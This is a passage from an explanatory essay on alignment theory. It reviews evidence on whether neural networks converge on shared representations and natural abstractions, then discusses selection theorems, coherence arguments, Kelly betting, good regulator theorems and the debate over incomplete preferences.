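*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from which each item's nearest neighbours are drawn. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size, but the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way, so the fall is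 not simply an effect of the measure. Agreement between pictures and text held steady, however, when the neighbourhood was set to the nearest 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection.

Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, a collection of categorized photographs, and had an AI model write long captions for them. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest patterns, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement found between two vision models. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, they reached 51–58%. Agreement peaked at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap, and the two kinds of model seem to arrange the detail differently.

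*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement between models extends beyond each item's neighbourhood. For each model, the researchers joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. When the researchers counted only shared links of similar length, the rise with size flattened out.

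The tree partly overlaps with the nearest-neighbour score. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may partly explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968. The tree also uses the same sparse sample that Koepke and colleagues criticised.

These results count more against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than against Wentworth's hypothesis. He expects different minds to share compact summaries such as "car" and "dog", but does not claim that they will agree on which of two cars looks more like a third. The definition of a natural latent does not involve distances, so disagreement about distances is not evidence against his hypothesis. Agreement on broad categories with disagreement about the detail is roughly what one would expect if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, but also if both models had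 learned human categories from human data.

Some evidence counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis's suggestion that systems should share more of their concepts as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. They found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer follow the old trend, and their agreement with the vision model has levelled off. The trend partly continues on the older language tests that Huh and colleagues used. The levelling off could also reflect the short Wikipedia captions or the choice of vision model, although it appeared with all four sizes of the vision model they tried.

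### Translating between models without a dictionary

Stronger evidence comes from converting one network's representations into another's. A text embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually produce lists with nothing visibly in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of these models without showing it the same passage embedded by both.

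The translator received a million embeddings from one model and a million embeddings of different passages from the other. It had to meet several demands during training:

- a second network, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell its translations from genuine embeddings;
- an embedding translated there and back should return to where it started;
- passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

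Jha and colleagues tested it by translating a passage's embedding and ranking 8,192 genuine embeddings from the target model by their closeness to the result. If the two models organised text in unrelated ways, the correct passage would rank about 4,096th on average. For models built on different underlying networks, it ranked first between 82% and 100% of the time, and its average rank was never worse than 2.9. Three of the five models share a type of underlying network, and pairs among them add little evidence because even an untranslated embedding is closest to its counterpart at least 99% of the time.

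The translators performed worse on text that was less like their training data, which consisted of questions put to a search engine and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, translators between models with different underlying networks matched between 1% and 60% of passages. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, one translator ranked the correct passage 3,233rd on average, not much better than guessing. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. A success therefore shows that a translation exists, but a failure might only mean that the method didn't find it.

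Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not establish whether anyone could compute the conversion between two agents' latents. Jha and colleagues computed a conversion between two models without using examples of correct conversions.

However, they translated whole embeddings, not individual concepts. An embedding retains much of the information in the original text, and for some pairs of models they extracted information about as many as 80% of a set of emails from the translated embeddings alone. If two embeddings each identify the same passage, each determines the other, whatever concepts the models use. Surprisingly, the conversion is regular enough to learn from the overall shape of the data. This is good evidence of shared organisation among text models, all of which learned from text that people wrote.

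### Networks that solve the same task differently

Some of the clearest disagreements come from tasks small enough for researchers to work out exactly what a network does. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining items, like adding hours on a clock.

On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2. A network can do this sum by treating each hour as one seventh of a turn. Five sevenths and four sevenths make one full turn and two sevenths, which is hour 2. The network could just as well treat each hour as two sevenths of a turn, or three sevenths. With two sevenths, hour 5 is ten sevenths and hour 4 is eight sevenths, and together they make two full turns and four sevenths, which is again hour 2.

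Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks consistently learned an algorithm of this general type, and they could describe the whole family of possible solutions. However, each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family, in an arbitrary order. They called this mixed evidence for universality. Universality had not failed completely, since the algorithms were related, but strict universality would have produced the same solution every time.

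The versions in the clock example differ only in encoding, because anyone who knows the angle in one version can work out the hour, and from that the angle in any other version. A theory based only on information would count them all as the same abstraction. But an interpretability researcher who had found the relevant angle in one network would still have to start the search again in the next.

Differences can also survive when two networks perform equally well. In the main experiment of *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks with different training histories were trained for the same 10,000 further steps. By the end, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on about 2.7% of examples, and a measure of how much their internal representations differed because of their history was still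 clearly above zero. If training led every network to one best representation, that difference should have faded, though it still might with longer training. For now, the result supports the worry that what a network learns depends on its training history.

Disagreement between sparse autoencoders needs more careful interpretation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the network being studied as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Some researchers hope that these features are the concepts the network actually uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting values. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared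 between runs.

The autoencoders were all trained on the same network, so their differences show that they are an unreliable tool for comparing concepts between networks. If two autoencoders trained on one network share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between autoencoders trained on two different networks would not be evidence that the networks have different concepts.

Newer work suggests that much of the mismatch comes from describing the same structure in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually, but they reflected structure that did reappear. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same flat field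 with different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. The theory of natural latents also allows different descriptions of the same structure.

Of these results, the orbit experiment is the hardest to reconcile with universal concepts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a model that predicts the paths of planets very accurately. They tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics by looking at how it extrapolates from a small amount of new information about forces. A model that had learned Newton's law should extrapolate in line with it, but this one did not. When the researchers fitted a formula to its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

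The present theory does not say that the model should have learned gravitational force, even though force looks like a fair candidate for the important concepts that minds must share if they predict the same world well. Suppose X₁ is the early part of a planet's path and X₂ a later part, both measured with a little noise. You can work out the shape, orientation and timing of the orbit from either part, and once you know them, the early measurements tell you almost nothing more about the later ones. The orbit is therefore an approximate natural latent. The force that produces it is a rule connecting positions to accelerations, and natural latents do not supply such rules. Testing the theory here would require looking inside the model for the orbit itself. The experiment is stronger evidence against the broader expectation that good predictors end up with a physicist's concepts, at least when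 they train on a single narrow task.

### Shared data and shared design as rival explanations

Different networks may learn the same concepts because they were trained on similar data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. People write captions while looking at the pictures, and photographers choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame. A network could learn "dog" and "car" from such data even if those categories were peculiar to humans. Koepke and colleagues regard the broad agreement between pictures and text as what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues accept a related point, that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human minds.

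*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It compared four language models and found that words related by topic clustered together reliably in three of them, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. If the models had converged on meaning, synonyms should have clustered at least as reliably as related words. Related words such as "doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same documents, so the pattern fits better with models that have all learned the same statistics about which words occur together, though the researchers warn that their data cannot settle the question.

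The design of a network can also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained settings scored higher on CKA than trained ones. Even a random network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, so two random networks that read the same text will partly agree. Shuffling the test items does not correct for this, because the similarity is real even though it does not come from learning. This objection is strongest when both networks receive the same input. It is weaker for a picture and its caption, which have no surface resemblance, so untrained networks would be unlikely to agree about them.

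In the same paper, trained models had similar representations before they settled on an answer (a CKA of 0.875) and much less similar ones afterwards (0.274). The models seem to encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also found that design mattered. The researchers trained networks to predict what would happen next in five environments, each with a different ready-made vision system, and compared them with one reference network throughout training. Two networks with differently trained vision systems became more similar to the reference on most tasks. The network with an older, convolutional vision system remained the least similar.

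Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying the world that networks learn from and the networks' design. If the world drives convergence, two networks of different designs trained in one world should agree more than two networks of the same design trained in different worlds; if design drives it, the same-design pair should agree more. Researchers would need data that people have not already sorted, such as recordings from simulated physical systems. They can't make this comparison with internet text and photographs, because nearly every large model has learned from roughly the same human record.

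### Why similar geometry is not a test of natural latents

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that two networks had learned a natural latent, which must satisfy both mediation and redundancy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two unrelated coin tosses, and two networks each record both results in the same way, so their representations are identical. The record satisfies mediation because knowing it leaves no uncertainty about either toss. But it fails redundancy because knowing only one toss leaves one bit of uncertainty about the record.

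Two networks can also hold the same natural latent without having similar representations. Suppose one network stores the position of an eight-position gear as an angle, so that position 1 lies next to positions 2 and 8. Another uses an arbitrary code in which position 1 lies next to 4 and 7. Any piece of the gear reveals the position, and each code determines the other, so the networks hold the same natural latent even though no position has any of the same neighbours in both codes. A high similarity score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to share a natural latent.

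Philosophers have a more general version of this complaint, called the disjunction problem. If something in a frog's brain responds both to flies and to small black pellets, correlations alone do not show whether it represents flies or "flies or pellets". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis have the same limitation. Two networks could have the same internal geometry because they track the same feature of the world or the same accidental feature of the data. The paper recommends studying what a network uses a representation for.

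A direct test on a trained network would measure mediation and redundancy themselves. For a network trained on videos of gears, it might go as follows:

1. Before looking inside the network, choose two parts of the world, such as two separate patches of the video that show pieces of the same gear. Call them X₁ and X₂.
2. Read a candidate latent Λ from the network's activations with a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, and round it to a limited number of values.
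3. For redundancy, train one predictor to guess Λ from X₁ alone and another to guess it from X₂ alone. Each predictor's average error in bits is an upper limit on the true uncertainty.
4. For mediation, compare how well Λ alone predicts X₂ with how well Λ and X₁ together predict it. The difference estimates the information that Λ has failed to capture.
5. Repeat the procedure on a network with another design and other training data, and check whether a simple formula converts one latent into the other.

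Suppose the gear has eight positions, so that its position carries 3 bits, and that in both networks each patch leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Λ and the mediation error is 0.2 bits. If the two networks also agree in their predictions, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that each latent determines the other to within 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 bits. That part is proven, so experiments need only test whether trained networks contain such latents in a form from which a simple formula can calculate them, and whether the conversion between networks is also simple. It would count against the universality hypothesis if good predictors regularly lacked such latents in worlds where a natural latent is known to exist. Experimenters should repeat the same steps on an untrained network for comparison, since a powerful enough formula could calculate the gear's position from almost any activations.

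Mediation would be the hard condition to test. A poor predictor may miss information that X₁ adds beyond the latent, and the latent would then appear to pass. It makes sense to begin with a small simulation, where the experimenter can calculate the right answer and check the predictor against it. None of the studies of similarity, translation or autoencoders described above measured either condition.

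### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

The mismatch between pictures and captions is also relevant to an older philosophical objection, that observers divide up the world according to their own senses and needs. Koepke and colleagues borrow a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, or perceived world. A tick's Umwelt consists of heat gradients, and a bat's consists of echoes. On this view, two systems share an abstraction because of what the systems have in common, not because of how the world is.

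It is easy to construct cases in which systems learn different concepts because their senses differ. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form the concept "blue". Different goals can have the same effect. If one player scores points for what happens in the top and bottom halves of a screen, and another for what happens at the rim and in the centre, they will probably divide the screen differently. For any concept, someone who searched long enough could perhaps find an observer that lacks it.

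Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about typical environments and broadly capable systems, so isolated exceptions do not refute it. A system could in principle track every particle instead of using natural abstractions, but this would take an impractical amount of computation. Goals also matter less once systems have to deal with one another. For example, if two players use the same screen, each needs the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Some differences are superficial, such as measuring length in metres, yards or cubits, when all cultures have a concept of length.

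Defenders also mention Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear and still learned to use the concepts of people who could. Her case shows that people can learn the same concepts through very different senses. It is weaker evidence about machines, because she had a human brain and human teachers.

The reply about typical cases is fair, but unless defenders say beforehand which environments and systems count as typical, they can dismiss every failure as atypical. Some concepts are also bound to depend on the observer. Whether work is "easy" or "tiring" depends on the abilities and body of whoever is doing it, so a machine could model rocks and planets much as people do and still have no concepts that correspond to these words. This matters for alignment because people care about such things.

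One version of the hypothesis does make a prediction that exceptions cannot explain away. If the world offers a set of distinct natural abstractions, systems with different senses and goals should use different selections from that set, rather than a continuous range of slightly shifted concepts. The two cameras would fit this prediction if the black-and-white system lacked "blue" but had the same "edge" and "shadow" as the other, and would contradict it if all its concepts had somewhat different boundaries. The similarity scores cannot distinguish these outcomes, because each score averages over everything the networks represent.

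## What selection theorems say and how they are proved

Wentworth's second program starts from the process that shaped a system, which partly determines what the system learns. In *Selection Theorems*, he proposed taking a selection pressure such as evolution, profit or gradient descent (the usual way of training a neural network) and deducing part of the type signature of the agents that survive it. Such a theorem predicts which agents will remain after selection, without claiming that they are ideal. MIRI had worked in the opposite direction, writing down conditions an ideal reasoner should satisfy and then looking for something that met them.

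*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a plain-language summary of the program, illustrates type signatures with a faulty cleaning robot. The robot prefers a polished floor until it has polished it, then prefers a bare one, so it polishes and strips the same room forever. Its goal specifies a preferred next state for each state of the room, but it needs a single ranking of all the states. The robot also treats its current camera image as the whole state of the world, so anyone can make it lose track of where it is by holding up a photograph of another room. A designer who scraps every robot that fails to finish the job selects against both faults without knowing about either.

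A theorem usually assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. Wentworth expects that a small number of fundamental theorems will eventually unify most of the core ideas. He also suggests starting from observations. For instance, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he asks whether this is a case of a general theorem about agents.

### Coherence and the money pump

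Suppose Dana owns a tent. She would rather have a bicycle than a tent, a guitar than a bicycle, and a tent than a guitar, and she will pay $1 for each improvement. A dealer swaps her tent for a bicycle, the bicycle for a guitar, and the guitar for her old tent. Dana now has the tent she started with and $3 less, and after a hundred such rounds she has lost $300.

No utility function describes Dana's preferences, because it would have to assign the guitar a higher number than the bicycle, the bicycle a higher number than the tent, and the tent a higher number than the guitar. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Refusing all three trades dominates what Dana does.

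Coherence theorems extend this idea to choices under uncertainty. Suppose a stallholder must choose her stock before she knows the weather. Umbrellas earn $100 in rain and nothing in sunshine, sunglasses earn $100 in sunshine and nothing in rain, and newspapers earn $40 either way. Tossing a coin to decide between umbrellas and sunglasses earns $50 on average whatever the weather, so it dominates newspapers. Newspapers also aren't the best choice under any belief about the weather, because umbrellas earn at least $50 on average if rain is at least 50% likely, and sunglasses earn more than $50 on average if it is less likely.

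If newspapers earned $60, nothing would dominate them. They would also be the best choice for anyone who thought the chance of rain was between 40% and 60%. The complete class theorem generalises this pattern. A policy for choosing actions is undominated if and only if it maximises

Σ_s P(s)·U(policy, s)

for some probability distribution P that gives every possible circumstance s a positive probability. U is the payoff in that circumstance. The theorem derives the probabilities from the fact that nothing dominates the policy, so they don't have to be put in at the start.

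The stallholder's choices only have to match those of someone who maximises expected utility. She need not calculate anything, so the theorem does not show what happens in her head. It also takes the list of circumstances and the payoffs as given. *Understanding Selection Theorems* identifies the payoffs as a weak point, because the theorems need a resource that anyone can measure unambiguously. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label for living things but not a basic physical quantity. A better theorem would derive the resource, just as existing theorems derive probabilities.

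### Why Kelly bettors end up with the money

The Kelly rule is more directly about selection. Take the coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A trader who always stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads multiplies it by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. After H heads and T tails, her starting wealth W₀ has become

W = W₀ · (1 + f)^H · (1 − f)^T.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum over independent tosses. By the law of large numbers, the average growth per toss then approaches

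g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is the expected change in log wealth from one bet. It is highest at f = 0.2, the Kelly stake.

Three traders in one market start with $1,000 each and stake 10%, 20% and 30% of their money on the same tosses. Their growth rates are 0.0150, 0.0201 and 0.0147. These differences compound, so after 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the trader who stakes 20% has about 99% of all the money.

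Luck can delay this for a long time. The trader who stakes 10% is ahead of the Kelly trader about 30% of the time after 100 tosses, about 6% of the time after 1,000, and almost never after 10,000.

The rule assumes a long series of independent bets, in which each trader reinvests everything and knows the odds. Under these conditions, selection by wealth favours traders who behave as if they maximised expected log wealth. They don't need to understand why, so a trader who follows a written rule to "always stake a fifth" does as well as one who can derive the formula.

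Whether evolution favours something like the Kelly rule also depends on how much of the risk a lineage's members share. Suppose 1,000 animals each take a gamble that leaves them with two offspring 60% of the time and none 40% of the time. If the gambles are independent, the next generation has about 1,200 members. A cautious lineage of the same size, whose members average 1.2 offspring after a win and 0.8 after a loss, would have only about 1,040. The riskier lineage grows faster because its risk is spread over many independent gambles. But if a single event, such as a drought, decides the outcome for every animal, the first loss wipes out the riskier lineage.

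### When a regulator needs a model

Neither result shows that an agent contains a world model, though another theorem seemed to. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two match part for part.

In their setup, a system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy H(Z). Suppose half of all nights are mild and half are cold. On mild nights a room always ends up at 20 °C. On cold nights a heater can bring it to 20 °C or 18 °C, and does each with equal probability. The room is then at 20 °C on 75% of nights, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.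 If the heater always brings the room to 20 °C, the entropy is zero.

The same argument shows that the best regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a fixed function of the state, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model" in their proof.

Wentworth criticised this definition in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Under it, a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model of a very complex system. So does one that always gives the same response, since a constant is also a function of the state. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. A commenter on the post questioned the measure of success, because a regulator that does nothing while a city's streets fill with rubbish makes the outcome perfectly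 predictable and so counts as good. Wentworth replied that maximising expected utility can be translated into minimising entropy, but he conceded that Conant and Ashby's proof does not work with his translation.

Thobani (2024) raises a similar doubt in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, arguing that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, so the theorem is not even evidence that good agents need one. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. This keeps part of the original intuition, but the model now depends on the observer's interpretation.

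Wentworth's repair, known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, adds memory and a choice of tasks. The regulator first sees some data X and stores a summary M. Later it receives Y, which determines the game it has to play, and it must respond using only M and Y. The theorem needs four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
- information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it;
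- storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions;
- the possible games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one game.

Suppose a sailor checks the weather each morning and sees one of four equally common signs. A red sky and a falling barometer each mean an 80% chance of a storm, haze means 30%, and a clear sky means 10%. In the evening she learns what job is on offer, but by then she has only her memory of the morning. The usual job earns 1 if the weather is calm and loses 1 in a storm, so she should accept if a storm is less than 50% likely. If this is the only job, she needs to remember just one bit, whether the risk was above or below 50%.

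Now suppose she is sometimes offered another job, which earns 1 in calm weather and loses 4 in a storm. She should accept it only if a storm is less than 20% likely, so she must also remember whether the sky was hazy or clear. But she never needs to remember whether she saw a red sky or a falling barometer, because they have the same implications for every job. Her memory needs three values, which take 1.5 bits on average, while remembering the exact pattern would take 2 bits.

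This example contains the whole proof. If two observations lead to the same beliefs, they call for the same action in every game, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they lead to different beliefs, some game calls for different actions, so the regulator has to store the difference. Therefore

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|X=x) = P(S|X=x′).

The memory distinguishes exactly as many cases as there are different beliefs about the system, which is a much better reason to call it a model.

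The theorem does not specify how memories are encoded, so the sailor could label her three memories with any symbols she likes. One commenter pointed out that the memory alone does not contain the probabilities, because different systems can lead to the same optimal memory. Recovering them also requires knowing how the regulator acts on each memory in each game. The theorem therefore shows what information an agent retains, but not whether the agent simulates anything or has parts that correspond to parts of the world.

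In a newsletter summary, one commenter applied the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as X and the network's weights as M. Another commenter urged Wentworth to have this argument written up as a paper. Wentworth thought the theorem would apply to most architectures but would need a careful setup for each one. He did not plan to write the paper soon, because he was more interested in when a model reflects a system's structure as well as its behaviour.

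### Agents that resemble committees

A market's internal state is who owns what, and the example of the Apple and Google shares showed that this can leave a market without a utility function. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two traders, Alice and Bob, both like peppers and mushrooms, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Suppose one of them owns nearly everything in the market, 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and someone offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Under the dialogue's utility functions, the trade would raise Alice's utility from 6.63 to 6.74 but lower Bob's from 6.54 to 6.37. The market therefore accepts if the owner is Alice and refuses if it is Bob, and an outsider who knows only the totals cannot predict which.

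In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth suggested that such a system acts like a committee of utility maximisers, or subagents, which accepts a trade only if no member objects. For example, an agent choosing between pepperoni and mushroom pizza might always keep whichever it already has. This could be a committee of two members who prefer different toppings and can each veto a swap. The agent isn't wasting anything, but no utility function over toppings describes it.

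*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) shows that indifference can't always explain a missing preference like the one in the pizza case. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both equal anchovy and therefore each other, but the agent prefers pepperoni. Two committee members can produce these preferences if one ranks the pizzas pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy and the other ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, because they agree only that pepperoni is better than mushroom.

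The committee version of coherence has a weaker conclusion, that an undominated agent with internal state need only be Pareto optimal. This means no available change would make one committee member better off without making another worse off. When Wentworth listed this result among existing selection theorems, he had proved it only without probabilities and described the probabilistic version as a conjecture.

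Some committees do behave like one person. Suppose Ann thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, and each has $100 in a betting pool. Under the Kelly rule, Ann puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and Bob does the reverse. The coin lands heads, and they divide the $200 in proportion to their bets on heads, so Ann ends up with $120 and Bob with $80. Now suppose an observer initially thought Ann and Bob were equally likely to be right. After seeing heads, the observer would use Bayes' rule to give Ann's view a 60% chance, which is the same as her share of the money. A market made up entirely of Kelly bettors is therefore equivalent to a single Bayesian who maximises expected utility.

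### Whether preferences must be complete

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that AI safety researchers had for more than a decade cited a theorem that doesn't exist, one showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the results usually cited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent can compare all the payoffs.

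The missing axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might have no preference between them, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg, so you instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

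Someone might try to exploit the gap. You swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. You had no preference against either swap, but you are a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you didn't prefer the egg to the album. He proves that, if the agent knows the coming trades and reasons ahead, the policy never conflicts with its preferences and protects it from every money pump of this kind.

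Many replies concerned the title. Critics said the cited results are plainly theorems about coherence, and that a theorem with debatable assumptions is still a theorem. Thornley was happy for them to use the word as they liked, but argued that none of these results supports the conclusion that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

A more substantial reply was that decision theory describes only behaviour, and an agent that remembers what it has turned down behaves like one with complete preferences, at least after enough choices. Thornley answered that this depends on what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but she may be getting exactly what she wants if she cares about whole sequences of trades. This is a good answer, because an observer who can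 always redescribe preferences in this way can make any behaviour look coherent and so cannot predict any of it.

Thornley's assumption that agents know the coming trades is more vulnerable. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It happens to choose C over A, then pays a penny to trade C for B and another penny to trade B for A, which it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw the trades would have taken A at once. Thornley wrote that if the agent lacked foresight, one could blame its ignorance rather than its preferences, but he had become less sure that foresight was a reasonable assumption about advanced AI. He accepted that this money pump might be a reason to expect transitive preferences. Under selection it doesn't matter which is to blame, because the agent loses the money either way.

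Another commenter found a flaw in the policy itself. Suppose you turn down a safe option for a gamble that is better on average, and the gamble goes badly. Thornley's policy could then forbid you from accepting a slightly worse version of the safe option, even if it is better than what the gamble left you with. Thornley amended the policy to apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since you turned down the earlier option.

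Wentworth argued for completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*. A committee that vetoes every swap involving anchovy may be stuck with mushroom when it could have traded mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Its members would all gain by agreeing in advance to accept certain trades with certain probabilities, so that they end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Each agreement of this kind removes some of the incompleteness, so agents that make all of them should end up with something close to a utility function.

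Thornley replied under the post that the argument works only against agents that refuse every trade they don't strictly prefer. An agent following his policy, the Caprice Rule, would foresee the offer of pepperoni and accept the anchovy first. It would already have the benefit of the agreement, and its preferences would still be incomplete.

Thornley is right that no theorem in his list rules out an agent with incomplete preferences and a sensible policy. The philosophers Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that decision theory should make room for such agents, since incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Thornley has not shown that training or evolution tends to produce these agents, but anyone who cites a theorem for the opposite claim has the burden of proving it.

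Wentworth conceded in *Selection Theorems* that neither the assumptions nor the type signature of the existing theorems is quite right for real agents. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that major problems with their implicit assumptions are the main reason the theorems fail for real agents, especially humans. For instance, the theorems assume that agents have no internal state, but humans and many agents trained by machine learning have one.

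### From a dominated strategy to an extinct one

Even a correct coherence theorem would show only that a better strategy exists. Wentworth adds that selection will tend to favour the better strategy, "all else equal", and this claim depends heavily on that condition.

Selection works against exploitable preferences only if the losses actually happen, and happen often enough to outweigh the cost of avoiding them. Suppose a dealer who exploits circular preferences turns up once in 10,000 trades and takes $3. The average loss is $0.0003 per trade. If checking one's preferences for circles costs $0.001 per trade in time and effort, traders who don't check will do better than traders who do. The same accounting applies to both sides of the dispute over completeness. One commenter pointed out to Thornley that his policy uses memory, because the agent has to keep track of everything it has turned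 down. Another noted that assigning consistent values to all options also takes a lot of resources.

The losses must also be in whatever selection favors. A strategy is dominated relative to the agent's own preferences, but evolution selects for offspring and a market selects for money. An animal that keeps failing to get the food it likes best may have more offspring than one that succeeds, if the food is bad for it. The Kelly rule avoids this problem because the quantity that grows is also the one being selected for. The cleaning robot that polishes forever also clearly does worse by the designer's standard, since it loses time and the designer wants finished rooms.

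Selection is also limited to strategies that actually occur. If every trader in a market has the same circular preferences, a dealer takes money from all of them, and no trader gains an advantage over the others.

### What is optimal and what training can reach

Most of these theorems describe the best possible agent, and some of their conclusions don't hold for agents that are only slightly worse. Suppose the sailor is offered the risky job only one evening in a hundred. With perfect decisions she earns 0.29825 per day on average. If she remembers only whether the risk was above or below 50%, she still makes the right decision about the usual job every time and loses only her profit from the risky one, so she earns 0.297, or 99.6% of the maximum. The Gooder Regulator theorem shows that the perfect sailor needs three distinct memories, but it doesn't cover the one who earns 99.6%, although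 a training process could easily stop there. Later theorems recover a world model from agents that are good enough but not optimal.

The theorem's assumption that the agent stores no more than it needs is also a problem, because a large network with spare capacity may not be penalized for storing more. It could remember indefinitely whether it saw a red sky or a falling barometer. Its memory would still contain everything the theorem requires, but would no longer match the agent's beliefs one to one.

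A selection process can also fail to reach the optimum. Suppose a world model has two parts, a memory and a mechanism for consulting it. Either part alone lowers the score by 1 because it takes up capacity, and both together raise it by 10. A process that starts with neither part, changes one part at a time, and keeps only improvements will never build the model, even though the agent with both parts dominates the agent with neither. Evolution and gradient descent are less rigid, because chance can carry them through a small loss and gradient descent adjusts many parts at once. But how often they get past such a loss depends on details of the process that a theorem about the optimum does not describe.

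A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* saw this generality as a strength and compared the program to the study of algorithms. Any method of sorting ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. The reviewer hoped that selection theorems would similarly hold for any architecture or training method. But unlike the sorting limit, which applies to every such method, a property of optimal agents need not hold for the agents that a particular training method finds.

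Wentworth's definition does allow theorems closer to real training, such as theorems about most optima or about "broad" optima, where small changes to an agent's parameters hardly affect its performance. Training is more likely to find and stay in a broad optimum than a narrow one because a broad optimum covers a larger region of parameter space. A theorem about broad optima would have to take account of how the network's parameters produce its behaviour, which the coherence theorems, the Kelly rule and the Gooder Regulator theorem all leave out.

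## Selection theorems checked on trained and evolved systems

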